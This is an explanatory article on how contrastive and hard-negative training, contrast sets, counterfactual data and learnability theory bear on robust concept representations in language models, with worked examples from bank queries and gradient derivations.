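# Contrastive and hard-negative training as a source of robust concept representations in language models

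## What are hard negatives and contrast sets, and what would make a concept representation robust?

Contrastive training methods teach a model to form similar internal representations of items that belong together and different representations of items that do not. Search engines and systems that pair pictures with captions rely on these methods, and developers of chat assistants use a related one when they train a model on preferred and rejected answers. Hard-negative training is the variant in which the mismatched items closely resemble matching ones.

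Training on near misses is appealing because a model that has seen only clear cases of a concept has had no chance to learn where the concept stops. Some philosophers have gone further and held that a term's meaning consists in what it rules out. Whether near misses actually make a language model's representation of a concept more robust is an empirical question, and it is muddled partly because researchers use both "hard" and "robust" to mean several different things.

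### A refund request and its neighbours

Casanueva, Temčinas and colleagues (2020) released BANKING77, a collection of 13,083 customer queries to a bank, in *Efficient Intent Detection with Dual Sentence Encoders*. Each query has one of 77 labels for what the customer wants, such as "request refund". The four queries below are from BANKING77, as reproduced in *SPILL* (2025), a paper on automatically grouping such queries.

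| Query | Label in the data | Role for the concept "refund request" |
|---|---|---|
| Can I have a refund? | request refund | positive example |
| What kind of documents do I need for the identity check? | verify my identity | easy negative |
| I requested a refund, and never received it … | refund not showing up | hard negative |
| I want to reverse a purchase. Can I cancel it? | request refund | hard positive, loosely |

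A positive example falls under the concept and a negative example does not. A hard negative is a negative that closely resembles a positive. A crude classifier that checks for the word "refund" correctly accepts the first query and rejects the identity question. It gets the other two wrong, and testing it on more identity questions would not reveal the problem.

A hard positive is an altered example that still falls under the concept. Most experiments keep the alteration small, often to one word ("Can I get a refund?"), so the complete rewording in the table is a larger change than usual. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues, 2024) compares hard positives with hard negatives for image captions. For a picture of brown grass, "blue grass" is a hard negative and "chestnut grass" is a hard positive. Each differs from the original caption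 by one word, and only the meaning of that word determines whether the caption is a hard positive or a hard negative.

Whoever writes the labels decides where a concept's boundary lies, and the distinctions can be fussy. "Could you assist me in finding my lost card?" and "I found my lost card. Am I still able to use it?" have different labels in BANKING77, and Casanueva and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories partly overlap. Overlap makes false negatives more likely, which are examples that the training procedure treats as negative even though they fall under the concept.

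Kamath and colleagues make hard negatives by editing text, so the difficulty lies in the wording. In *Contrastive Learning with Hard Negative Samples*, Robinson, Chuang and colleagues (2020) instead define a hard negative as an item that the model currently places close to the anchor (the example under comparison) even though their labels differ. The item may share no words with the anchor, and it may stop being hard as training continues. Robinson and colleagues point out that the items nearest an anchor are the most likely to share its label, so when nobody has checked the labels, choosing harder negatives brings in more false negatives. A careful human editor mostly avoids this problem, but marks the boundary only where the editor thought to.

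### Vectors, encoders and probes

"Close" here has a numerical meaning. Language models turn text into vectors, which are lists of numbers, commonly hundreds or thousands of them. An encoder is a model whose job is to turn a whole text into one vector. To compare two texts, one usually takes the cosine similarity of their vectors $x$ and $y$:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and dividing by the denominator removes the effect of their lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

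An imaginary encoder that represents each text with two numbers might map "Can I have a refund?" to (3, 4), the complaint about the missing refund to (4, 3), the request to reverse a purchase to (12, 5) and the identity question to (−4, 3). The cosine similarities to the first query are 24/25 = 0.96 for the complaint, 56/65 ≈ 0.86 for the request to reverse a purchase and 0 for the identity question. The encoder separates the unrelated text but ranks the near miss above a true instance, an order that training on hard negatives is meant to reverse.

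Text encoders are usually trained in two stages. Nussbaum and Duderstadt (2025) follow this recipe for Nomic Embed v2 in *Training Sparse Mixture Of Experts Text Embedding Models*. In the first stage, the encoder trains on batches of 16,384 pairs, each a query and a document that answers it. Each query's own document is its positive, and the other documents in the batch are negatives, most of them easy. A contrastive loss (InfoNCE is the standard form) penalises the encoder when the positive fails to outscore the negatives. The second stage adds ten hard negatives per query, which an existing encoder picks out as similar to the query but not recorded as its answer. To limit false negatives, the selection rule accepts a candidate only if it scores below a set fraction of the positive's score, typically 95%. For example, if the positive scores 0.80, the rule rejects any candidate that scores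 0.76 or above.

Generative language models, the kind behind chat assistants, instead predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make each prediction, they compute a vector for every token at every layer of the network. These vectors are the model's activations. The prediction task does not explicitly require texts about refunds to end up near each other in the vector space, but a concept may still produce a regular pattern in the activations, often a direction in that space. Researchers call this pattern a concept representation.

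Researchers commonly use a linear probe to look for a concept representation. They run many labelled texts through the model, record the activation vector $h$ for each, and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that $w\cdot h+b$ is positive for refund requests and negative for everything else, without changing the model. The fitted $w$ is a direction, and a text's position along it is the probe's estimate of whether the concept is present. Belinkov (2021) explains in *Probing Classifiers* that many researchers prefer linear probes because a more elaborate classifier might compute the property from features that the model never uses. His main caution also applies to linear probes: high accuracy shows that the activations carry the information, but not whether the model uses it to produce an answer.

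### The same edits as a test and as a lesson

Near misses can serve to examine a model or to teach it, and the literature has a name for each use.

Contrast sets are used to evaluate models. *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets* (Gardner, Basmova and colleagues, 2020) proposed them because ordinary test sets have the same gaps as the training data. In one dataset on whether a sentence follows from another, the words "sleeping", "tv" and "cat" almost never occur where the answer is yes. A classifier can use this pattern as a shortcut and still score well on a test set drawn from the same source. To build a contrast set, an expert takes a test item, called the pivot, and makes small edits that typically change the correct label. For example, if Colonel Collins "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut, she was picked first. Changing "once"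 to "before" reverses the order of events. Formally, a contrast set around a pivot $x$ is any sample of labelled inputs $(x', y')$ within a small distance $\epsilon$ of $x$. In practice, experts judge whether an edit is small enough instead of calculating a distance.

Gardner and colleagues score a model by contrast consistency, the share of contrast sets in which it gets every item right. This measure is much stricter than accuracy. If each set contains a pivot and one edited version with the opposite label, a classifier that ignores the edit gives the same answer to both, so it scores 50% on accuracy and zero on consistency.

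Contrast sets differ from adversarial examples, which are edited to make a particular model change its answer while the correct label stays the same. Gardner and colleagues recommend writing contrast sets without consulting any model's output, so that the items reflect the task and not one model's quirks. They also acknowledge that the method has only negative predictive power. A model that fails has the boundary wrong near the pivot, but a model that handles a few edits correctly may still have it wrong, since nobody can write down every neighbour of a sentence.

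Counterfactually augmented data is meant for training. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label became true, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" to "one of the wildest" and raised the rating from 3 stars out of 10 to 8. Both the original and the revision went into the training data, in the hope that whatever the pair has in common (the genre, the actors, the length) would stop predicting the label.

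Contrast sets and counterfactual training data can look identical, but they should be kept separate because editors tend to repeat the same kinds of edits. Kaushik and colleagues found recurring ones, such as changing the star rating or putting scare quotes around praise to suggest sarcasm. A classifier trained on such edits can learn these patterns and then do well on test edits by the same people, without learning more about what makes a review favourable. Gardner and colleagues withhold their contrast sets from training for this reason. A gain on edited test items is therefore stronger evidence of a robust representation when the training edits came from a different source.

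### Four meanings of "robust"

A concept representation is robust, roughly, if it keeps tracking the concept when irrelevant features of the input change. Researchers measure this in at least four ways, and a method can improve results on one measure while worsening them on another.

**Accuracy on new domains** can be measured by training the classifier on bank queries and testing it on messages to an airline. This is the most practical of the measurements but the hardest to interpret, because vocabulary, text length and the mix of labels all change at once. It is still more demanding than testing on held-out data from the original source. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) observes that such data tends to contain the same biases as the training data.

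**The answer should change correctly when the meaning changes.** Contrast sets measure this, as do the directional tests in CheckList, a method that Ribeiro and colleagues adapted from software testing. For example, if a system judges two questions about the population of England to be duplicates, and the tester replaces "England" with "Turkey" in one of them, the system should now judge them to be different. Some directional tests only require that the sentiment score not rise when a sentence like "You are lame." is added to a complaint on social media.

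**A robust representation should stay stable when the meaning stays the same.** CheckList checks this with invariance tests. For example, swapping one city for another in an airline complaint, or introducing a typo, should not change the predicted sentiment. *Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) applies the same types of test to language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. Kamath and colleagues combine this requirement with the previous one. The match between an image and its caption should fall when an edit produces a hard negative, and stay about the same when it produces a hard positive. They call failure on hard positives oversensitivity.

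Those two edit tests have to be used together. A system that ignores every edit is perfectly stable but never changes its answer when it should. One that changes its answer after every edit also does so when it shouldn't, yet it would appear to do very well on a contrast set in which every edit flips the label.

**A clean internal direction.** The tests so far examine only a model's answers. This one examines the model's internal activations and relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that language models encode meaningful concepts as approximately linear directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version, on which some features have such directions, from a strong one, on which nearly all do. It adds the further ideal of disentanglement, in which different features have directions at right angles, so that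 changing one leaves the others unchanged. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) sets out three meanings of "linear". It can mean that a simple probe can read the concept off the activations, that pushing the activations along a direction changes the output accordingly (steering), or that each activation vector is a sum of such directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations count as the same.

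A direction is unclean when it mixes the concept with something else. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction recovered from a finite set of contrasting examples may pick up other factors that happen to co-occur in them. For example, a direction found by comparing refund requests with identity questions may track talk of purchases as much as the act of asking for money back. It would then pass a probe test on similar data but give the wrong result for a customer whose refund never arrived. Even a clean direction doesn't guarantee good answers because, as Belinkov points out, the model may not use it.

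### What the near misses have to beat

Suppose one classifier trains on 1,000 refund requests and 1,000 unrelated queries, and a second trains on the same 2,000 texts plus 1,000 near misses. If the second does better on any of the four measurements, the improvement may come from the near misses or just from having more training data. To tell which, the first classifier would also need 1,000 extra texts that are not near misses.

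A model trained on a thousand extra hard negatives can be compared with one trained on a thousand extra examples of another kind, and each kind isolates a different factor. Ordinary queries with their ordinary labels control for the amount of data. Refund requests, either newly collected or paraphrased, test whether a model learns more from examples the concept excludes than from further instances of it. With unrelated negatives, the two models differ only in how hard their extra negatives are.

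Some studies control for the number of training examples. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Kaushik and colleagues train one model on about 8,300 unedited sentence pairs and another on the same total number of edited and unedited pairs. *PairCFR* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) expands the training sets of its comparison models, which use no counterfactual data, to match its own in size, in one case by adding paraphrases made by translating sentences into another language and back. Robinson and colleagues need almost no extra work to keep the number equal, because their method gives more weight to the harder negatives already in the batch and adds no new texts.

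However, comparing equal numbers of revised and unedited reviews ignores the extra time and money that revision takes. Crowd workers needed roughly five minutes to revise each film review, at 65 cents apiece, while tens of thousands of unedited reviews were already available with labels. A developer with a fixed budget could get a great many unedited reviews for the price of a thousand revised ones, so better results at equal numbers would not show that revision was the better use of that budget.

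## Can a concept be learned from positive examples alone?

A developer could also spend the whole annotation budget on refund requests and collect no negative examples. Learning theorists have studied the extreme case, in which the learner eventually sees every positive example but no negative ones. Whether it can learn the concept depends on which other concepts it has to rule out, and for many families of concepts it cannot.

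In his 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*, E. Mark Gold treated a language as a set of strings and asked whether a learner could work out which set, from a known class of candidates, was the true one. The learner receives one piece of information at a time and makes a guess after each. It succeeds if, from some point on, its guesses are all the same and all correct. In the abstract, reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, Gold distinguishes two sources of information. A "text" lists the strings of the language in any order, each at least once. An "informant" goes through all possible strings and tells the learner which ones belong. With an informant, a learner can identify any context-sensitive language, a very broad class. With a text, it cannot learn even the class of regular languages, which is much simpler and includes patterns such as "any number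 of a's followed by one b".

The argument applies to more than grammar. Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, points out that the "sentences" can carry any information and that the complexity of a single language is irrelevant. The difficulty comes from how the candidate languages overlap. A concept also picks out a set of items, so learning one involves the same difficulty.

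### The hypothesis that is too wide

Suppose a bank honours refund requests made within a certain number of days of purchase, and a learner has to work out the rule from honoured requests only. The possible rules are a one-day limit, a two-day limit and so on without end, plus no limit at all.

After seeing honoured requests from as late as day 30, the learner might guess "no limit". If the true limit is 30 days, no honoured request will ever contradict that guess. The learner could instead always guess the longest delay it has seen. That works for every finite limit, but if there is no limit, the learner will keep revising its guess forever.

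Johnson's version of the proof shows that no cleverer strategy helps. An adversary gives the learner requests from day 1 until the learner guesses a one-day limit, then adds requests from day 2 until it guesses two days, and so on. A learner that always raises its guess never settles on an answer, so it fails if the truth is "no limit". If it instead stays at 14 days or jumps to "no limit" when requests from day 15 arrive, the adversary keeps sending requests from the first 15 days, and the learner is permanently wrong if the true limit is 15 days.

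A single refusal on day 31 would rule out "no limit" and every limit of 31 days or more. With labelled negatives, a learner can eventually identify the true set in any list of candidates by always guessing the first one that fits all the labels so far. Each wrong candidate differs from the true set on at least one item, and the informant eventually labels that item, so every wrong candidate listed before the true one is ruled out. Positive examples cannot rule out a candidate that is too broad, because they all fit it.

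Dana Angluin showed exactly when positive examples are enough in *Inductive Inference of Formal Languages from Positive Data* (1980). Each concept $C$ in the family must have a tell-tale, a finite set of its instances that no narrower concept in the family fully contains, and an algorithm must be able to list it. Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess $C$ without the risk that its guess is too broad. For example, one request from day 30 is a tell-tale for the 30-day limit, since every shorter limit excludes it. "No limit" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of requests also fits a limit equal to its longest delay.

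Positive examples are enough if "no limit" is removed from the candidates. They are also enough for any finite family of concepts, because a finite number of examples can rule out every concept narrower than the correct one. Gold's theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning the difference between "Dalmatian" and "dog" from positive examples, but it also doesn't show how many would be needed.

### Producing instances and knowing the boundary

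Recent work applies this theory to language models. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) contrasts Gold's negative results with a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan on generation. In their task, the learner must produce new valid strings but need not identify the language. Positive examples are enough for this task in every countable collection of infinite languages. In the bank example, a learner that generates only requests made no later than the latest one honoured will always produce valid requests, but it may never know where the limit is.

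Positive examples alone are often not enough if the learner must be able to produce everything that is valid and nothing that is invalid. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, prove that for most collections of languages, a large class of models that includes next-token predictors cannot do both from positive examples. With negative examples as well, both become possible for every countable collection.

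Recognising errors also requires knowing the concept's boundary. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, model the true statements as a language and ask whether a detector can eventually tell if a model produces anything outside it. They prove that a detector can do this from true statements alone exactly when the language is identifiable in Gold's sense, and can always do it when also given labelled false statements. One of their illustrations appears to be mistaken, though the theorem doesn't depend on it. They say that no detector exists when the candidates are the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2 and so on, but the smallest number in such a set identifies it, so that number alone is a tell-tale.

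Karbasi and colleagues take their result as support for training on human feedback. That interpretation is reasonable, but the result gives little indication of how much feedback is needed. Their detector has unlimited computing power and eventually receives a label for every possible statement, whereas a developer may have limited computing power and only a thousand hard negatives.

### Winston's near misses

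Patrick Winston's 1970 MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning Structural Descriptions from Examples*, describes a program that learned concepts such as "arch" from examples and near misses built with toy blocks. The teacher first showed it an arch made of two upright bricks with a third across the top, and the program recorded the parts and the relations between them. The teacher then showed a near miss in which the uprights touched. Since this was the only relevant difference, the program added the requirement that the uprights not touch. From another near miss, in which the top brick lay on the ground, it learned that the uprights must support that brick. Further positive examples loosened the description. For example, an arch with a wedge on top showed that the top piece need not be a brick.

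A negative example in Gold's setting only rules out candidate languages, whereas Winston's near miss identifies which feature matters because it differs from an arch in only one respect. If the uprights touched and the top brick was also missing, the program could not determine which change had disqualified the structure. Winston's method also needs a teacher who already knows the concept and a program that can represent relations such as "touches" and "supports".

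Near misses are more useful than other negatives even when no teacher explains the difference. To choose between a narrow concept and a wider one that contains it, a learner needs a negative example that fits the wider concept but not the narrow one. For "Dalmatian" and "dog", that means a dog of another breed, since both concepts already exclude cats and teapots. In a collection of 10,000 pictures that includes 100 dogs, 10 of them Dalmatians, only 90 of the 9,990 pictures without a Dalmatian show another breed. A developer who picked negatives at random would need about 111 on average to get one that helps.

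### The size principle

Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths gave the best-known reply to the case for negatives in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference* (2001). A learner who sees three Dalmatians and no other dog has some evidence against "dog", because three random dogs would probably not all have been Dalmatians. Their size principle makes this precise. If a hypothesis $h$ covers $|h|$ items and all $n$ examples fall under it, the probability of those examples is

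$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid h)=\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

If any example falls outside $h$, the probability is zero. With 10 Dalmatians and 100 dogs, the comparison after three Dalmatians is

$$\frac{(1/10)^3}{(1/100)^3}=1{,}000$$

The examples are 1,000 times as likely if the concept is "Dalmatian" as they are if it is "dog". A learner who initially thought "dog" ten times as likely as "Dalmatian" would still end up favouring "Dalmatian" by 100 to 1.

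If the label is certain, one poodle labelled "no" rules out "dog". If 5% of labels are wrong, that "no" has a probability of 0.95 under "Dalmatian" and 0.05 under "dog", so it favours the narrow concept by only 19 to 1. Two extra Dalmatians labelled "yes" would favour it by 100 to 1. A near miss can therefore be weaker evidence than two extra positives when labels are imperfect.

Positives do much worse when the two concepts are almost the same size. If the wide concept covers 100 items and the narrow one 99, each positive multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow concept by only 100/99, so it takes 688 positives to reach 1,000 to 1. A single correctly labelled negative that only the wide concept covers still rules that concept out. This is the strongest theoretical argument for near misses, since positives are slow to correct a slightly wrong boundary.

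The size principle's factor of $1/|h|$ assumes that the examples are drawn independently and at random from the concept itself, an assumption Tenenbaum and Griffiths call strong sampling. Under weak sampling, someone picks items without regard to the concept and then labels each one as inside or outside it. If three items picked this way are all Dalmatians, both "Dalmatian" and "dog" predict with certainty that all three will be labelled positive, so the labels favour neither hypothesis.

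Real training data may fit neither description. A developer who collects refund requests by searching for the word "refund" will miss "I want to reverse a purchase". A learner that assumes strong sampling would treat this absence as evidence and learn too narrow a concept.

Random sampling alone isn't enough either. Kalavasis and colleagues assume that examples are drawn at random, but they allow any distribution that gives every valid string some probability. The Bayesian learner also needs an assumption about how often each instance would appear if a given hypothesis were true.

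Johnson shows why indirect negative evidence doesn't refute Gold's theorem. A learner uses such evidence when it notices that a certain kind of sentence never turns up, and the theorem covers every learner, including those that do this. But the theorem's definition of learning requires success on every possible sequence of examples, however contrived. Johnson compares this with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which proves that no accurate calculator can compute every arithmetical truth but doesn't make calculators less useful in practice. For concepts in ordinary data, how well the examples represent the concept matters more than whether an adversary could choose a sequence that defeats the learner.

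### Next-token training has negatives built in

Karbasi and colleagues treat pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, as learning from positive examples alone. This is a fair idealisation for whole statements, since the training text doesn't come with a list of false ones. But the model also learns to predict each token, and for each prediction the training procedure treats every token that did not occur as a negative.

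At each position, the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the token that actually comes next is $t$, the cross-entropy loss is

$$L=-\log p_t=-z_t+\log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

To see how training changes the scores, differentiate the loss with respect to $z_i$. The second term gives $e^{z_i}/\sum_j e^{z_j}$, which is just $p_i$. The first term gives −1 for the observed token and 0 for the others. Hence

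$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}=p_i-y_i$$

where $y_i$ is 1 for the observed token and 0 for every other token. Training moves against the gradient, so it pushes the observed token's score up in proportion to $1-p_t$ and every other token's score down in proportion to $p_i$.

*Learning Concepts, Not Tokens* (Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani, 2026) gives the example "this sticker can be placed here", where "attached" or "put" would work as well as "placed". The table below uses invented probabilities and a vocabulary of five words. The third column applies the formula above, and the last column shows the result when all three suitable words count as correct.

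| Word | Model's probability | Change in score, only "placed" correct | Change in score, all three correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| placed | 0.2 | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| attached | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 |
| put | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| found | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| eaten | 0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

Ordinary training pushes the score of "attached" down harder than that of "eaten", because the model assigns it a higher probability. The built-in negatives are therefore weighted towards the hard ones, much as in the method of Robinson and colleagues, and some of them are false negatives. An update can still raise a synonym's score despite this downward pressure, because it changes weights that many words share. A word's probability also depends on how the other scores change.

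The synonyms keep some probability because other texts use them. If "attached" follows in 20% of such contexts and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, the upward and downward pushes on that probability cancel out. Next-token training teaches the model how often people use a word in a context. It doesn't distinguish a rare but correct word from an equally rare incorrect one.

Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 also builds in something like the size principle. A model that spreads its probability evenly over 100 dogs has a loss of $\log 100$ on each Dalmatian, while one that spreads it evenly over the 10 Dalmatians has a loss of $\log 10$. After three examples the total difference is $\log 1{,}000$, the same evidence as before. The sampling problem also applies here, since a model trained on unrepresentative text will learn the wrong boundary.

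### Replacing one correct word with several

Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when synonyms stop being negatives. They replace the single target with a set $T^*$ that contains the original word and its synonyms in that context, and use the loss

$$L_{\text{concept}}=-\log\sum_{i\in T^*}p_i$$

For words in the set, the gradient becomes $p_i-p_i/P$, where $P$ is the total probability of the set. This is never positive, so training raises the scores of all the synonyms, as in the table's last column. For words outside the set, the gradient is still $p_i$, so "found" and "eaten" remain negatives. Because the method corrects false negatives but keeps the true ones, it does not test whether a concept can be learned from positives alone.

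They applied this to nine models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Falcon families. They trained on only 8,000 passages of at most 256 tokens, taken from one of two web collections, C4 or OpenWebText. They built synonym sets only for nouns, verbs and adjectives that form a single token, which made up about 24% of all tokens. To build a set, they took the model's 100 most likely words at that position and kept those whose vectors had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 to the original word's. In a second variant, a chat-tuned version of the model chose the synonyms. For words with synonym sets, a weight $\lambda$ mixed the new loss with the ordinary one, and $\lambda=1$ meant the new loss alone.

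Zhang and colleagues compared their models with the original ones and with models given ordinary next-token training on the same passages. They also trained models on random word sets of the same sizes, to test whether any blurring of the target would help. Finally, they gave some models ordinary training on copies of the passages with synonyms swapped in, to test whether the benefit comes just from seeing more related words.

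The main test was agreement with human ratings of how similar two sentences are, measured by rank correlation over nine datasets and multiplied by 100. With C4 as the training text, concept training beat ordinary training in all nine models, by 0.5 to 4.3 points. It also gave better average results on 15 other tasks that use the models' vectors, including BANKING77. Accuracy rose slightly on science and factual questions but not on common-sense questions.

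Concept-trained models predicted nouns, verbs and adjectives better than models with ordinary training, but their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was about 1 to 2 points higher over all tokens. When Zhang and colleagues gave these words five times the weight in ordinary training, the models predicted them even better, but agreement with human similarity ratings was lower. Extra weight on meaningful words therefore doesn't explain why concept training improved that agreement.

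Concept training seems to have adjusted the vectors in a general way, with less reason to think it taught the boundaries of particular concepts. Supplying synonyms for one word per passage worked about as well as supplying them for every eligible word, and a quarter of the passages was enough. The tests also don't measure whether a model rejects near misses. If a synonym set wrongly includes a word that the model already confuses with the original, training widens the concept. Zhang and colleagues spot-checked the sets by hand and warn that the method may extend concepts too far.

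An earlier study by Iyer, Jurafsky, Shani and colleagues, *Beyond Tokens* (2026), tested how well models predict text from new domains. It trained Llama-3-8B with synonym sets for nouns, using YouTube comments, arXiv abstracts or *New York Times* abstracts. In eight of nine pairings of training and evaluation text, a concept-trained model's perplexity worsened least from the change. However, the comparison favored concept training because it included four concept-trained variants and only one model trained in the ordinary way. After further training on nine classification benchmarks, all the models performed about equally well.

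The advantage in the later study also disappeared when Zhang and colleagues finetuned their models with a contrastive loss on whole sentences. They used 50,000 triplets, each containing a sentence, a second that follows from it and a third that contradicts it. The table shows the similarity results for two of the nine models, trained on C4 with synonyms chosen by the chat-tuned version.

| Earlier training | Qwen 1.7B, before | Qwen 1.7B, after | Llama 8B, before | Llama 8B, after |
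|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 42.50 | 79.64 | 52.54 | 82.41 |
| next-token only | 44.19 | 80.02 | 52.48 | 82.37 |
| synonym sets, λ = 1 | 48.18 | 79.93 | 53.51 | 82.24 |
| random sets, λ = 0.25 | 42.39 | 80.04 | 49.23 | 82.01 |
| random sets, λ = 1 | 18.19 | 80.07 | 45.10 | 81.94 |

Before contrastive finetuning, the Qwen model trained on random sets scored 30 points below the one trained on real synonyms, but afterwards it scored marginally higher. For each of the nine models trained on C4, the five versions were within 0.86 points of one another on this test after finetuning. Every triplet contains both a matching sentence and a contradicting one, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from the negatives.

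## How does a contrastive loss shape a representation, and does it need negatives?

A contrastive loss has one term for the positive and one for each negative, which helps to separate their effects. Its gradient gives the direction and strength with which training pushes each vector.

### InfoNCE and its gradient

InfoNCE turns training into a multiple-choice test. As van den Oord, Li and Vinyals set out in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), the task is to pick the positive out of a set that otherwise contains only negatives. Call the anchor's vector $v$, the positive's $v^+$ and the negatives' $v_1^-,\dots,v_m^-$. All have length 1, so the dot product of two vectors is their cosine similarity. The loss for one anchor is

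$$\ell=-\log\frac{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau}}{e^{v\cdot v^+/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^m e^{v\cdot v_i^-/\tau}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ is positive and sets how sharply the loss distinguishes between similar scores. The loss is otherwise the cross-entropy used in next-token training, with the candidate texts in place of the vocabulary and their similarities to the anchor as the scores.

Write $p_+$ for the softmax weight of the positive (the fraction inside the logarithm) and $p_j$ for the weight of negative $j$. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, derive the gradients:

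$$\nabla_{v_j^-}\ell=\frac{p_j}{\tau}\,v\qquad\qquad\nabla_{v^+}\ell=-\frac{1-p_+}{\tau}\,v$$

Training moves against the gradient, so each negative moves directly away from the anchor in proportion to its weight, and the positive moves towards the anchor in proportion to $1-p_+$, where $p_+$ is the positive's weight. Because the weights add up to 1, the pull on the positive equals the combined push on the negatives. Both are close to zero when $p_+$ is near 1.

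Suppose the anchor is "Can I have a refund?" and the temperature is 0.1. The positive is a paraphrase with a similarity of 0.8. The complaint about a refund that never arrived has a similarity of 0.7, and the identity question has a similarity of 0.1. The three exponentials are $e^8\approx 2{,}981$, $e^7\approx 1{,}097$ and $e^1\approx 2.7$, which give the weights in the third column below. The last column adds a false negative, another customer's refund request with a similarity of 0.9.

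| Text | Similarity to anchor | Weight | Weight with the false negative added |
|---|---|---|---|
| paraphrase (positive) | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| missing refund (hard negative) | 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| identity question (easy negative) | 0.1 | 0.0007 | 0.0002 |
| second refund request (false negative) | 0.9 | – | 0.67 |

Training pushes the hard negative away from the anchor about 400 times as strongly as the easy one ($e^6\approx 403$). The softmax gives more weight to negatives closer to the anchor, so nobody has to label them as hard. A higher temperature weakens this effect, and at $\tau=0.5$ the ratio falls to about 3.

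The false negative receives two thirds of the total weight and accounts for 88% of the repulsion. Most of this training step would push one refund request away from another, which is why developers of text encoders try to filter out such items.

### Alignment and uniformity

Over a whole dataset these pulls and pushes produce two tendencies, which Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, called alignment and uniformity. An encoder has good alignment if positive pairs get similar vectors. It has good uniformity if its vectors spread evenly over the hypersphere, the surface made up of all vectors of length 1. For an encoder $f$, Wang and Isola measure the two with

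$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=\mathbb E_{\text{positive pairs}}\,\|f(x)-f(y)\|^{\alpha}\qquad\quad \mathcal L_{\text{uniform}}=\log\,\mathbb E_{\text{random pairs}}\;e^{-t\|f(x)-f(y)\|^2}$$

where $\mathbb E$ stands for an average and $\alpha$ and $t$ are positive constants, often both 2. Lower is better for both.

Four equally common texts, each encoded as a point on the unit circle, show how the second formula behaves when $t=2$. If all four share one point, $\mathcal L_{\text{uniform}}$ is $\log 1=0$, the worst possible value. If two sit at one point and two at the opposite point, it is about −0.69. If the four are evenly spaced around the circle, it is about −1.35. The average squared distance between random pairs is 2 in both of the last two arrangements, so this simpler measure would not detect the crowding in the first of them.

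Wang and Isola proved that InfoNCE optimises both properties when the number of random negatives $M$ grows without limit:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{InfoNCE}}-\log M\;\longrightarrow\;-\frac1\tau\,\mathbb E\big[f(x)\cdot f(x^+)\big]+\mathbb E_x\Big[\log\mathbb E_{x^-}e^{f(x)\cdot f(x^-)/\tau}\Big]$$

The first term is lowest when positive pairs have identical vectors. The second is lowest when the vectors cover the sphere evenly, if an encoder can achieve this.

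To test whether alignment and uniformity matter for later tasks, they trained 306 encoders on photographs with different mixtures of the losses. The encoders that classified best had low values on both measures. When they continued training one of the encoders on alignment alone or uniformity alone, its accuracy fell, but training on both raised it.

Wang and Isola also trained encoders on the two measures alone, in place of InfoNCE. Accuracy on ImageNet-100, a set of photographs of 100 kinds of object, rose from 72.8% to 74.6%. But for sentence encoders that treated neighbouring sentences in books as positive pairs, accuracy in classifying sentiment fell from 77.5% to 73.8% on film reviews and from 83.9% to 81.0% on product reviews. Wang and Isola describe optimising the measures directly as comparable to contrastive learning or better, which fits their image results more closely than their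 text results.

### Giving hard negatives more weight

A uniform spread keeps unpaired texts apart whatever they are about. To favour the negatives that an encoder confuses with the anchor, Robinson and colleagues replace the ordinary distribution of negatives $p(x^-)$ with

$$q_\beta(x^-)\propto e^{\beta f(x)\cdot f(x^-)}\,p(x^-)$$

The vectors are scaled so that their dot product includes the division by temperature. Setting $\beta=0$ leaves the loss unchanged, while $\beta=1$ squares the ratio between any two negatives' terms in its denominator. The complaint about the missing refund would then count about 163,000 times as much as the identity question, up from about 400.

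The same step also increases the effect of false negatives. In the example, the wrongly labelled refund request outweighs the true hard negative by about 7 to 1, and setting $\beta=1$ raises the ratio to 55 to 1. Robinson and colleagues therefore subtract an estimate of what the false negatives contribute. The estimate uses altered copies of the anchor, such as crops of the same picture, and an assumed probability that a random item belongs to the anchor's class.

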